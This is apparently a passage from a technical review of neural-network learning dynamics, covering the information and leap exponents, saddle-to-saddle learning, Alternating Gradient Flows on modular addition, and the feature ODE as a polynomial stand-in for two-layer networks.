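Let k be the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient. For small m, the lowest power dominates, so dm/dt ≈ c·m^(k−1), where c = k·uₖ². Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) call k the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*.

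For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant rate and becomes substantial after a time of order 1/c. For k = 2, it grows exponentially, like the slope in the two-weight model, and takes a time of about ln(d)/(2c) to become substantial from its starting value m₀ ≈ 1/√d. For k = 3, integrating dm/dt = cm² gives 1/m₀ − 1/m = ct, so the time is about 1/(cm₀) = √d/c. For all k ≥ 3, the time grows as d^((k−2)/2).

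Converting time into a number of examples N requires one more step. With learning rate η, N examples correspond to a time t = ηN/d. A fixed η would give N of order d^(3/2) for k = 3, but each example also moves m at random by about η/d. After N examples, these random moves add up to about η√N/d, and they must not exceed the starting overlap of 1/√d. So η can be at most √(d/N), and substituting this into N = dt/η gives

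N ≈ d·t².

For k = 3 this is d², and for larger k it is d^(k−1). Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online learning succeeds with roughly this many examples and fails with fewer, apart from logarithmic factors. For k = 2, their proof of success needs a little more than d·(ln d)² examples, and failure is certain well below d·ln d. The last column below leaves out constants:

| Information exponent | Example of φ(z) | Time to escape | Examples needed | For d = 3,000 |
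|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | 1 | d | 3,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | ln d | d·ln d | 24,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | √d | d² | 9,000,000 |

A small change in the function can change its exponent a lot. The cubic z³ has an exponent of 1 because it contains a linear part, and subtracting 3z removes that part and raises the exponent to 3. Functions that aren't high-degree polynomials can also have higher exponents. For example, *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists an exponent of 4 for z²·e^(−z²).

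When k is at least 2, training uses almost all of its examples to reach a substantial overlap. The rest takes only about d examples, whatever the exponent. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues with d = 3,000, runs started at m = 0.5 converged quickly and stayed close to the predicted curve for both z² and z³ − 3z. Runs from random starts spent most of their time near m = 0 and left that region at visibly different times.

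The closed equations do not capture this scatter. In the limit of large d, the starting overlap is zero, and for k ≥ 2 a solution that starts at zero stays there. The equations give the right order of magnitude for the search time, but they describe an individual run accurately only after the search ends.

A student can also get stuck if its activation function differs from the teacher's. The coefficient uⱼ² in the loss then becomes the product of the two functions' coefficients, so a degree contributes only if both functions contain it. For example, a linear student gets no signal from the target z² − 1. If the products at degrees 2 and 4 are equal in size but opposite in sign, the overlap rises to 1/√2 and stops. Networks with many hidden units and trainable output weights are less likely to get stuck this way, since they can combine several units to fit the target.

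### Staircase functions

When the target depends on several directions, learning some of them can speed up learning the others. Take the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ and a hidden unit with small overlaps m₁, m₂ and m₃ with the three directions. The unit's correlation with the term z₁z₂ is proportional to m₁m₂, so this term increases m₂ at a rate proportional to m₁. That rate is tiny at first, but the linear term soon makes m₁ large, and m₂ then grows as fast as if the target were linear in z₂. Once m₂ is also large, the term z₁z₂z₃ increases m₃ in the same way. A network with suitable output weights can learn all three directions with about d examples.

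If the middle term is missing, m₂ and m₃ each grow in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially, as in the case k = 2. For the target z₁z₂z₃ alone, each overlap grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and the count scales as d², as it does for an exponent of 3. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced the leap exponent, which is the largest jump in degree that the network has to make along such a staircase. It is 1, 2 and 3 for these three targets. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) explains that training moves from one saddle of the loss to the next and that the largest jump determines how long it takes.

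A linear network cannot learn the product of two coordinates at all. When the coordinates are Gaussian, this target has an exponent of 2, so a nonlinear student can learn both of its directions with only a logarithmic factor more examples than a linear target requires.

The lowest-degree terms don't always identify individual directions. The sum Σₚ zₚ² over perpendicular unit directions doesn't change when the bₚ rotate within their span, so it identifies only that subspace. Higher-degree terms are then needed to identify the directions, but the search is confined to a small subspace. For targets with perpendicular directions, *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) obtains a sample count that grows linearly with d, about as many examples as learning each direction separately within a known subspace would need.

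### Using an example twice

The information exponent describes online learning, and a second pass over the same example can change the count. Suppose that the student's output is still close to zero, so that y − f is close to y. The first update adds (η/d)·y·φ′(h)·x to a unit's weights. When the same x comes back, its pre-activation has moved from h to h + ηyφ′(h), because |x|² is close to d. The second update is therefore proportional to

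y · φ′(h + ηyφ′(h)),

which contains y², y³ and higher powers of the label. The network effectively learns from a transformed label, which may have a lower exponent. For y = z³ − 3z, squaring the label reduces the exponent from 3 to 2, and cubing it reduces the exponent to 1, since the average of y³z is 324 and not zero.

The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the label can reach. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) states that for polynomials of any degree, it is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that SGD on a two-layer network can learn with a number of samples determined by this smaller exponent. In the example with d = 3,000, that would mean thousands of samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, instead of the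 nine million that online learning takes.

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) shows that online learning can also use fewer examples. Replacing the loss with a smoothed version reduces the number needed for k ≥ 3 from d^(k−1) to about d^(k/2). So the information exponent measures how hard a target is for one particular algorithm. Most image networks see each training example many times, so the large online counts may overestimate how many examples they need. But the closed equations for Q and R don't apply to repeated examples, and calculating the whole path then requires dynamical mean-field theory.

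### One large step

A single gradient step on a large batch is simple enough to work out for a wide network. Let the output start near zero and the target be a function of one projection b·x. The average update to hidden unit i is ηaᵢ⟨yφ′(wᵢ·x)x⟩, where aᵢ is its outgoing weight. Since wᵢ starts almost perpendicular to b, the leading term is

Δwᵢ ≈ η aᵢ · ⟨φ′⟩ · ⟨y(b·x)⟩ · b.

Every hidden unit moves along the same direction, so the step adds a rank-one matrix to the random weights. If η is large enough, the units respond strongly to b·x, each with its own slope. Refitting only the output weights then combines these responses into a nonlinear function of b·x.

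Jimmy Ba and colleagues analysed this procedure. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of that analysis, the first step aligns the weights with the linear part of the target, and with a large enough learning rate the refitted network can predict better than kernel methods and networks with random features. Alex Damian and colleagues proved related guarantees.

The leading term vanishes if the target has no linear part. The next term is smaller by a factor of about √d, because it contains the initial overlap wᵢ·b. The sampling noise in the update has size √(d/N), so it drops below the signal only when N exceeds about d². Online learning needs about d·ln d examples for the same target, since it can build up the overlap gradually. Yatin Dandi, Hugo Cui and their colleagues extended the analysis to several large steps and found that the network learns the directions one after another if the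 target has the staircase property.

One-step theories give explicit formulas for the first features a wide network learns. They don't describe the path that small steps would take, and they model a training procedure that few people use, because the output layer is refit separately.

### Many directions of unequal strength

Quadratic activations allow many target directions at once. If every hidden unit computes (wᵢ·x)², the output is xᵀSx, where S is the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. Let the target be xᵀS*x, and leave out the constant offset between the two functions. Gradient flow on the average loss then gives, up to a choice of time unit,

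dS/dt = (S* − S)S + S(S* − S).

Symmetric matrix factorization obeys the same equation. With an aligned initialization, a direction with target strength s therefore follows the same S-shaped curve and becomes visible at a time proportional to 1/s.

If the i-th strength falls as i^(−γ), the number of directions that the network has learned by time t grows as t^(1/γ), apart from logarithmic factors. The loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the remaining directions, which falls as t^(−(2 − 1/γ)) for γ > 1/2. With γ = 1, doubling the training time halves the loss. As in linear networks with very many modes, the separate steps merge into a smooth curve. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies scaling laws of this type for SGD. As with the target Σₚ zₚ², the equation predicts the subspace and the strengths but not what an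 individual unit computes, because rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves S unchanged.

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) extends this setting to a target with several stages. The target first computes many hidden features, each a random combination of degree-q polynomials in the Gaussian input. It then sums the squares of these features with weights of size aᵢ ∝ i^(−γ) and applies a final function to the sum. The features are nonlinear, and a learner has to find them before it can make good use of the later stages.

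Their learner estimates one layer at a time. For the first layer, it takes all pairs of degree-q polynomials and averages their products, multiplied by the label, over N examples. The result is a large matrix with one outlying eigenvalue of size about aᵢ for each hidden feature and random noise of size √(d^q/N). The i-th feature therefore emerges from the noise at

N ≈ d^q / aᵢ².

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues prove that the learner recovers a feature when it has far more than this number of examples and misses it when it has far fewer. The total error from the missing features falls as (N/d^q)^(−1 + 1/(2γ)) for γ > 1/2. With γ = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data.

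In simulations with d = 400, q = 2 and γ = 0.4, the features appeared in the predicted order, although the thresholds were blurred at this size. Standard fixed kernels that treat all input directions alike need more than d^(2q) examples to learn anything useful about this target. Here that is about 26 billion examples, compared with a scale of 160,000 for the layered method.

Here, features are learned in order as the sample size grows, whereas the Saad–Solla equations give their order in training time. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues cite earlier work that connects their matrix method to gradient descent, but their theorems cover only the matrix method. They also give the learner the layered structure in advance. For γ > 1/2, they prove the power law only for a linear final function and conjecture that it also holds for nonlinear ones.

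### When the width grows with the dimension

The overlap equations lose their advantage when the numbers of hidden units and target directions grow with d. If the student and teacher each have 1,000 hidden units and the input has 1,000 dimensions, there are 1.5 million distinct overlaps but only one million student weights. Zhou and colleagues study this case, with equal widths and fixed output weights, by following the distribution of the overlaps.

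Early in training, every overlap between a student and a teacher unit is small, of order 1/√d. Zhou and colleagues treat these overlaps as jointly Gaussian, which gives closed equations for two summary variables that track the linear and quadratic parts of the target. In this stage the student learns a quadratic approximation to the target, which determines the teacher's weights only up to a rotation. The predicted loss falls in two stages and then plateaus.

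The third drop comes with specialization, when a substantial fraction of the student units line up with individual teacher units. The terms of degree three and above drive this change. If r is the lowest such degree with a nonzero coefficient, it begins after a number of examples of order

K^r / (log K)^(r−2).

For tanh, r is 3, and for the ReLU it is 4 because the cubic coefficient is zero. At K = 1,000, this makes the estimate about 145 times larger for the ReLU, ignoring constants. Learning the linear and quadratic parts first removes some of the noise in the gradient and shortens the wait by a constant factor.

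Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of equations for the dynamics after this point. They can estimate when individual features form, and they can describe how the match improves once every student unit has a fixed partner. Describing the transition between these two stages still requires the whole matrix of overlaps. They also assume, without proof, that the summary variables become deterministic at large width.

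### Inputs that are not independent Gaussians

In real data, input coordinates are correlated and have different variances. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the loss depends on overlaps of the form wᵀΣb. But the update to this overlap involves wᵀΣ²b, whose update involves wᵀΣ³b, and so on. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) therefore follows a separate set of overlaps for every power of Σ. High powers of Σ are combinations of lower ones, so the number of variables needed grows with the number of distinct eigenvalues, and a small set is enough if Σ has only a few. Elizabeth Collins-Woodfin and colleagues derived matrix-valued differential equations for multi-index targets in this setting, again with a fixed number of learned and target directions.

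Correlations can also change how hard a target is to learn. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023) shows that if the hidden direction is sufficiently aligned with the directions of large input variance, the number of examples a suitably normalized training method needs no longer depends on the information exponent. The example counts for independent inputs may therefore be far too high for data that varies most in the useful directions.

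Goldt and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption by feeding MNIST images to the student and the teacher. The final loss was nearly the same as with Gaussian inputs, for students of various sizes. The central limit theorem makes this plausible, since a pre-activation is close to Gaussian when it sums hundreds of pixels with weights unrelated to the images. But a random teacher still generated the labels. A network that learns to recognize digits develops weights that match strokes and loops, so its pre-activations can be far from Gaussian.

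Real labels raise a further problem, because the equations require the target's directions and Hermite coefficients as inputs. These are known exactly when a teacher network generates the labels, but for labelled photographs someone would first have to estimate them, and finding the directions is most of what feature learning does.

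## Learning from very small initial weights, one feature at a time

The summary-variable equations require knowing the target's directions in advance. If a network starts from weights very close to zero, theorists can often work out which directions it will find, even if the inputs aren't Gaussian. Training then alternates between long plateaus, where the loss barely changes, and short drops, where the network learns a feature. Instead of calculating the continuous path, theorists can list which feature appears at each drop, when it appears, and how far the loss falls.

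### Why training breaks into steps

In the two-weight model with target slope s = 1, the learned slope u reaches one half at about t = ½ ln(1/u₀). The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the target takes ½ ln 81 ≈ 2.2, regardless of u₀. For u₀ = 0.001, the halfway point comes at t = 3.45, so the climb takes up much of the run. The halfway point moves to 13.8 for u₀ = 10⁻¹² and to 55 for u₀ = 10⁻⁴⁸. If time is measured in units of ln(1/u₀), the climb approaches an instantaneous jump as u₀ approaches zero.

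During the wait, the network stays near a saddle point. When all the weights of a two-layer network are zero, every gradient vanishes, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. This fixed point is unstable, so small weights grow away from it. *Focus and Dilution* (2026), which analyses attention models, shows that the linearized equations around such a saddle stay accurate for a time of order ln(1/ε) when the weights start at size ε. After leaving the saddle, the network approaches a second fixed point, where it has learned one feature and its unused units are still near zero. If more remains to learn, the second point is usually also a saddle, and the process repeats. Researchers call this process saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

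### Dormant and active units

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as an algorithm for two-layer networks trained by gradient flow on squared loss. The activation function must satisfy φ(0) = 0, so that a unit with zero weights contributes nothing. The algorithm divides the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, which produce the output.

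Let θ stand for all the weights of one dormant unit, incoming w and outgoing a. Its utility is the average product of its output and the current residual:

U(θ) = ⟨aφ(w·x) · r(x)⟩,  r(x) = y(x) − f_active(x).

Dormant units hardly affect the output, so the residual stays constant on a plateau and each dormant unit moves independently of the others. Write |θ| for the length of the weight vector and θ̄ = θ/|θ| for its direction. Near the saddle,

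d|θ|/dt = κ |θ|^(κ−1) U(θ̄),

dθ̄/dt = |θ|^(κ−2) · (the part of ∇U(θ̄) perpendicular to θ̄).

Here κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the lowest-order term of the utility. It is 2 for a linear unit and 3 for a unit that squares its input. The direction of a unit's weight vector θ changes about 1/|θ| times as fast as its length, so a small unit can turn towards a useful feature long before it grows.

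A unit activates when its length reaches one. Integrating the first equation shows that this happens when the accumulated utility

S(t) = κ ∫₀ᵗ U(θ̄(t′)) dt′

reaches the threshold

c = ln(1/|θ(0)|) for κ = 2,  c = (|θ(0)|^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ > 2.

The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Start with every unit dormant, so that the residual equals the target.
2. Let each dormant unit turn in the direction that increases its utility, and keep track of its accumulated utility.
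3. Activate the first unit to reach its threshold, and store the lengths and directions of the others.
4. Run gradient flow on the active units alone until the loss stops falling. In the limit this takes no time.
5. Compute the new residual and return to step 2, unless no dormant units remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

For the two-weight model with s = 1 and equal weights, the utility is ½ along the unit's direction, so S = t. With u₀ = 0.001, the weight vector starts with length √0.002, and the formula predicts activation at t = 3.11. A length of one corresponds to u = ½, which the model reaches at t = 3.45. The prediction is early because the formula ignores how the residual shrinks as the weights grow. The gap stays at about 0.35 for smaller u₀, so the relative error falls from 10 per cent at u₀ = 0.001 to 2.5 per cent at u₀ = 10⁻¹².

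Steps 2 and 4 are themselves gradient flows, and together they have as many unknowns as the network has weights. Running the algorithm on a computer is therefore no great saving over training. It becomes a short calculation only where theorists can find the maxima of the utility and the minima of the loss by hand. Kunin and colleagues do this for four kinds of network, with different degrees of certainty:

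| Network | Features, in order of appearance | Evidence that gradient flow behaves this way |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | Input coordinates, by accumulated correlation with the residual | Proof in the limit of zero initial weights |
| Fully connected linear | Singular modes, strongest first | Conjecture, with supporting simulations |
| Linear attention | Principal components of the input, largest first | Formulas for the loss levels, lower bounds on the times, simulations |
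| Quadratic, on modular addition | Fourier frequencies, largest coefficient first | Theorems about separate steps, simulations |

### Correlated inputs

Suppose a diagonal network learns the target 2x₁ + x₂, where the inputs have variance one and correlation 0.5. We measure time in units of ln(1/α), where α is the size of the initial weights. The inputs' correlations with the target are 2.5 and 2, so their accumulated utilities grow at these rates. A coordinate activates when its accumulated utility reaches one, which happens at t = 0.4 for the first coordinate. Its coefficient then jumps to 2.5, the best value while the other coefficient is zero, and the loss falls from 3.5 to 0.375.

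By then the second coordinate has accumulated 0.8. Its correlation with the residual has dropped to 0.75, so it reaches the threshold of 1 after another 0.2/0.75 ≈ 0.27 units of time and activates at t ≈ 0.67. The coefficients then jump to 2 and 1, and the loss reaches zero. Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion had already proved that gradient flow follows such a sequence as α goes to zero, provided the inputs have no accidental linear dependencies. Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the same sequence, including when a coefficient has to change sign. In that case, the coordinate first returns to dormancy and later activates again.

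Mixing the hidden units of a fully connected linear network can leave its function unchanged, so Kunin and colleagues track perpendicular directions rather than individual units. The largest available utility is half the top singular value of the correlation between residual and input, so for whitened inputs the strongest mode activates first, at time ln(1/α)/s. This matches the order and leading-order timing given by the exact mode equations. For other inputs, they conjecture that the network passes through the best linear fits of rank one, two, three and so on. Simulations agreed with the conjecture even when the principal components of the inputs didn't match the modes, where the independent mode equations fail.

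The linear attention model learns to do regression from examples in its input sequence. Each attention head multiplies three groups of weights, so κ = 3. The maximum utility for a principal component with variance λ is proportional to λ². If the heads start equally small and have already aligned, halving the variance therefore makes the wait about four times as long.

### Fourier features in modular addition

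Modular addition is the task of computing the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Interpretability researchers have repeatedly found that networks trained on this task represent numbers with sines and cosines, so it is a good test of whether a theory can predict features already found by inspecting trained networks.

Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a template vector of p entries, shifted cyclically by a places. The network receives the templates for a and b and has to produce the one for a + b. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of both inputs and squares it. Let mₖ be the size of the template's k-th Fourier coefficient, and let Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ be the sizes of the corresponding coefficients of the unit's two incoming weight vectors and its outgoing one. The initial utility is then proportional to

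Σₖ mₖ³ Aₖ Bₖ Cₖ cos δₖ,

where δₖ measures how far the phases are from matching. The frequencies don't mix, and the utility is largest when all three weight vectors are cosines at the frequency with the largest mₖ, with matching phases.

The calculation of the next step assumes that a group of units aligned to this frequency activates at once, although the algorithm activates units one at a time. Six units are enough to fit the frequency completely. Fitting it removes its term from the utility and leaves the others unchanged, so the next group learns the second-largest frequency. After each drop, the remaining loss is the sum of mₖ²/p over the unlearned frequencies.

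They tested this with p = 20, 18 hidden units and a template made of three cosines. For units that start aligned with a length of 0.01, the formulas give:

| Frequency | Coefficient size | Loss after learning it | Earliest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.56 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.31 | 88 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 700 |

The loss starts at 6.56. Halving a coefficient multiplies the minimum wait by eight. In the experiment, gradient descent learned the frequencies in the predicted order and stayed close to a numerical run of the algorithm from the same initial weights. The times in the table are lower bounds because they treat alignment as instantaneous. As the initial weights shrink, this approximation becomes accurate for κ = 2, but for κ = 3 alignment and waiting take comparable times.

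The formula given by Kunin and colleagues suggests that the utility has other local maxima, although they also state that it has none. Suppose a unit has all its weight on a weaker frequency, and a small fraction ε moves to the strongest one. The weaker term loses an amount of order ε², and the stronger term gains only one of order ε³. Units can therefore settle on weaker frequencies during the first plateau. The network should usually still learn the frequencies in the same order, since units on weaker frequencies grow more slowly, but that order then depends partly on the random start. For the usual one-hot template, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it depends entirely on the random start because all the Fourier coefficients have the same size.

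### An energy function for each unit

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses the one-hot version and starts from ordinary random hidden weights. Only the output weights are small. At first the output layer fits the training data using the random features, while the hidden layer barely changes. The gradient that reaches the hidden layer then pushes each unit uphill on the energy

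E(w) = ½ |Σⱼ ỹⱼ φ(w·xⱼ)|²,

where ỹⱼ is the label vector of example j minus the average label. This is closely related to the utility. If the residual equals the centred target, the best outgoing weights of fixed length give a utility proportional to √E.

For quadratic units and odd p, Tian proves that every local maximum of the energy is a single Fourier frequency and that all of them have the same height, p/16. The theorem also covers other finite groups, with their irreducible representations in place of frequencies. It gives all the possible features but does not order them. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy has local maxima only at the missing ones, much as the updated residual guides the dormant units in Alternating Gradient Flows.

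The analysis also shows that a number of randomly chosen training pairs proportional to p·ln p is enough to preserve the Fourier maxima, and the measured boundary between memorizing and generalizing followed this scaling. Near the boundary, the result depended on the learning rate. With p = 127 and training on 20 per cent of all pairs, the Adam optimizer found Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 it found features with higher energy that didn't generalize.

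When the output weights are small, the early gradient is mostly signal. Larger output weights add noise, and the hidden layer then depends on a later signal proportional to the weight decay. In runs with p = 71, trained on 40 per cent of the pairs, the network eventually generalized with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Tian doesn't calculate how long each stage lasts, so this theory predicts which features can form but not when they do.

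### Other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why saddles of this kind are so common. They consider any layer that adds up the outputs of similar units, such as neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. They prove that every fixed point of a narrow network can be turned into fixed points of a wider network that computes the same function, for example by splitting one unit into two copies. Adding a unit with zero weights also works if such a unit always outputs zero.

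They also prove that training preserves certain relations between units. Units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and a unit whose weights are all zero can stay at zero. In ReLU networks, proportional units remain proportional. A wide network that satisfies such relations behaves like a narrower one, and gradient flow can lead from a saddle with h effective units to one with h + 1. The network's function therefore becomes more complex as linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, and attention models gain heads.

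These theorems show that suitable paths exist. Zhang and colleagues give only heuristic arguments that training from small random weights stays near those paths, and only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their incoming weights. Linear units (κ = 2) learn features at different times because the features differ in strength in the data, as in silent alignment, while quadratic units (κ = 3) do so mainly because their random starting sizes differ. For example, with equal utilities of ⅓, quadratic units with starting lengths of 0.001 and 0.0008 would activate at about t = 1,000 and t = 1,250. Linear units with the same starting lengths and utilities of ½ would activate at about t = 6.9 and t = 7.1, too close together to produce separate drops in the loss.

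For ReLU networks on general data, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) approximates the early dynamics by a function that depends on the data but not on the number of units. The function's extrema are linked to the learned features, but the results don't identify those features. Results for deep networks mostly concern the first step, leaving the origin. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that the optimal direction for this step is biased towards low rank, with the largest singular value in layer ℓ at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other (twice as large at layer 16). They suggest, but don't prove, that a full sequence of saddles follows.

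### When the steps overlap

The separation into events gets worse as the initial weights grow or the features become more alike in strength. Take two linear modes with s = 1 and s = 0.8, both starting from u₀. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one should still be near zero if the steps are separate:

| Starting value u₀ | Progress of the weaker mode |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 24% |
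| 10⁻⁶ | 7% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5% |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general rule for the linearized equations. If the weights start at size ε, their part along the weaker mode has size about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) by the time the part along the stronger mode reaches order one. With s₂/s₁ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.5, so the network learns both modes almost together. This mechanism does not separate modes of equal strength. Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, cites a result by Daniel Gissin and colleagues that shallow linear models need exponentially small initial weights to learn in steps, while deeper ones need only polynomially small weights.

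The algorithm starts from dormant units, which are missing when the weights start at ordinary sizes. A unit whose weight vector already has length one has an activation threshold of zero, so it is never dormant. Even with very small initial weights, the way the weights are parameterized can make the network learn several features at once. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), linear attention with separate key and query matrices learns the input's eigenvectors one at a time, but a version that merges the two matrices learns them together in a single sharp drop in the loss.

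Kunin and colleagues' algorithm covers only two-layer networks, and they have no general proof that it matches gradient flow as the initial weights approach zero. They acknowledge that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. A smooth curve may still be the sum of many small steps, as it is in linear networks with very many modes. But the features near the middle of such a sequence have almost equal strengths, so separating them in time can require initial weights far smaller than anyone uses.

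## Simpler models that imitate a network's training

The methods so far simplify a network's own equations, usually by taking a limit or restricting the data. A looser strategy is to write down a different model whose training is easy to solve, then check by experiment whether real networks behave like it. Nam (2024) calls this a physicist's approach in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*. The model can be very simple, but there is no guarantee in advance that it will match a real network.

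### Polynomials in place of neurons

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, apply this strategy to two-layer networks. (An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) They blame most of the difficulty on the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so doesn't combine well with matrix algebra. Their substitute is deep polynomial regression:

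f(x) = ⟨B, ψ(Ax)⟩.

Here A is a trainable square matrix that stretches and rotates the input. The fixed operation ψ takes the vector h = Ax and lists all products of its entries: the constant 1, each hᵢ, each hᵢhⱼ, and so on. It multiplies the products of degree ℓ by √(c_ℓ/ℓ!), where the constants c_ℓ depend on the imitated network's activation function. B holds one trainable readout weight for each product, and the angle brackets denote an inner product.

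The model keeps two trainable linear steps with a nonlinear step between them, and with enough terms it can approximate any reasonable function. But ψ acts on the whole vector and keeps the degrees separate, whereas each neuron of an ordinary network mixes many degrees. If A is fixed, the model reduces to polynomial regression, a kernel method with fixed features. Training A changes the kernel. The features are therefore the directions that A amplifies, and AᵀA corresponds to WᵀW in a network with incoming weight matrix W.

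Turnbull and colleagues connect the two models through an intermediate one, the semi-frozen network. They factor W into UA, where U determines how each neuron mixes the input directions, then fix U at random values and train only A and the output weights. This assumes that the neurons form a uniform population in which no single neuron matters. To make the semi-frozen network work, they had to double the quadratic part of the activation function by hand. They suspect the factor at degree ℓ is ℓ!, but they have not proved it.

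The next step is better justified, because for a very wide semi-frozen network and small inputs, the feature kernel depends only on the inner product of Ax and Ax′, and its Taylor series is the kernel of deep polynomial regression. The series also gives the constants c_ℓ, each of which is the square of the activation function's ℓ-th derivative at zero.

### The feature ODE

Let the inputs xᵢ be independent Gaussian variables with small variances γᵢ, and let zᵢ = xᵢ/√γᵢ be the rescaled inputs. The target is a sum of Hermite terms with coefficients v_α, where α lists the degree in each coordinate. For example, z₁z₂ has α = (1, 1), and the pure quadratic (z₁² − 1)/√2 has α = (2, 0).

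Training starts from B = 0 and A = I/√d, where d is the number of inputs. Suppose that A stays diagonal, with entries aᵢ. A product with degrees α then equals

∏ (aᵢxᵢ)^αᵢ = ∏ aᵢ^αᵢ · γᵢ^(αᵢ/2) · zᵢ^αᵢ.

B has a separate entry for each ordering of the factors, such as x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, but these entries start equal and stay equal, so one number b_α can represent them all. If b_α is the length of the vector of these entries, the factorials from the orderings, from ψ and from the Hermite polynomials cancel. The model's coefficient on the term α is then c̃_α b_α ∏ aᵢ^αᵢ, with

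c̃_α = √c_|α| · ∏ γᵢ^(αᵢ/2),

where |α| is the total degree. Each additional degree brings another small factor √γ, so products of higher degree than the target needs grow too slowly to matter. The loss becomes

L = ½ Σ_α (v_α − c̃_α b_α ∏ aᵢ^αᵢ)².

The feature ODE is gradient flow on this loss. It has one variable b_α for each term in the target and one variable aᵢ for each coordinate the target uses. For the linear target z₁, the loss is ½(1 − c̃ab)², which is the loss of the two-weight model with an extra constant c̃. The two weights start unequal, at a = 1/√d and b = 0.

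The matrix A stays diagonal only if no two target terms of the same degree differ in parity (odd or even) at exactly two coordinates. The staircase functions z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ meet this condition, but z₁ + z₂ does not. To learn z₁ + z₂, a network has to turn its weights towards a direction between the two coordinates. The full polynomial model can do this too, but the feature ODE can only stretch coordinates chosen in advance. This is a serious restriction for a theory of features, because z₁ + z₂ is about the simplest target that requires a rotation.

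### How long each target takes

For a target with a single term, gradient flow gives aᵢ·daᵢ/dt = αᵢb·db/dt, and therefore

aᵢ² = aᵢ(0)² + αᵢb².

Most of the training time passes while the error is still close to its starting value of one. During this time db/dt ≈ c̃ ∏ aᵢ^αᵢ, and substituting for the aᵢ leaves an integral over b alone. The results for equal starting values a(0) are

- z₁: (1/c̃) · ln(2/(√c̃ · a(0)))
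- z₁z₂: π/(2c̃ · a(0))
- (z₁² − 1)/√2: π/(2√2 · c̃ · a(0))

Take γ = 0.01, all c_ℓ = 1 and a(0) = 0.1, the starting value for 100 inputs. The constant c̃ is then 0.1 for the linear target and 0.01 for the other two. The last two columns give the time at which the model's coefficient reaches half its target, first from the full feature ODE and then with A frozen at its starting value:

| Target | Estimated learning time | Halfway time | Halfway time, A frozen |
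|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 41 | 41 | 6,900 |
| z₁z₂ | 1,571 | 1,553 | 69 million |
| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 1,111 | 1,099 | 69 million |

The short formulas are accurate to about one per cent here. Because b starts at zero, freezing A is the same as freezing the NTK, and it makes the quadratic predictions more than 40,000 times too slow.

The two quadratic targets have the same c̃, but the product takes √2 times as long as the pure quadratic. In the pure quadratic, the weight a₁ appears twice, so its gradient is twice as large and a₁² grows as 2b². Early in training, db/dt = c̃(2b² + a(0)²) for the pure quadratic and c̃(b² + a(0)²) for the product. Rescaling b by √2 turns the pure quadratic's time integral into the product's, multiplied by 1/√2.

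Staircase targets have no such formula yet, but the equations show how much learning the first term speeds up learning the second. By the time the model has learned z₁, the weight a₁ has grown from 0.1 to about 3.2. The remaining term z₁z₂ then behaves like a linear target with c̃ = 0.01 × 3.2, and the model learns it in roughly another 150 units of time instead of 1,571.

### Which networks follow the equations

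Turnbull and colleagues compared these predictions with two-layer networks of 8,192 neurons in μP scaling, trained on fresh Gaussian data. Each input had 100 coordinates, and the variance of the i-th was proportional to (i + 6)^(−1.8). The activation function was the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, shifted by 0.5. Without a shift, many activation functions lack terms of some degrees in their Taylor series. For tanh, c₂ is zero, so the polynomial model could never learn a product of two inputs.

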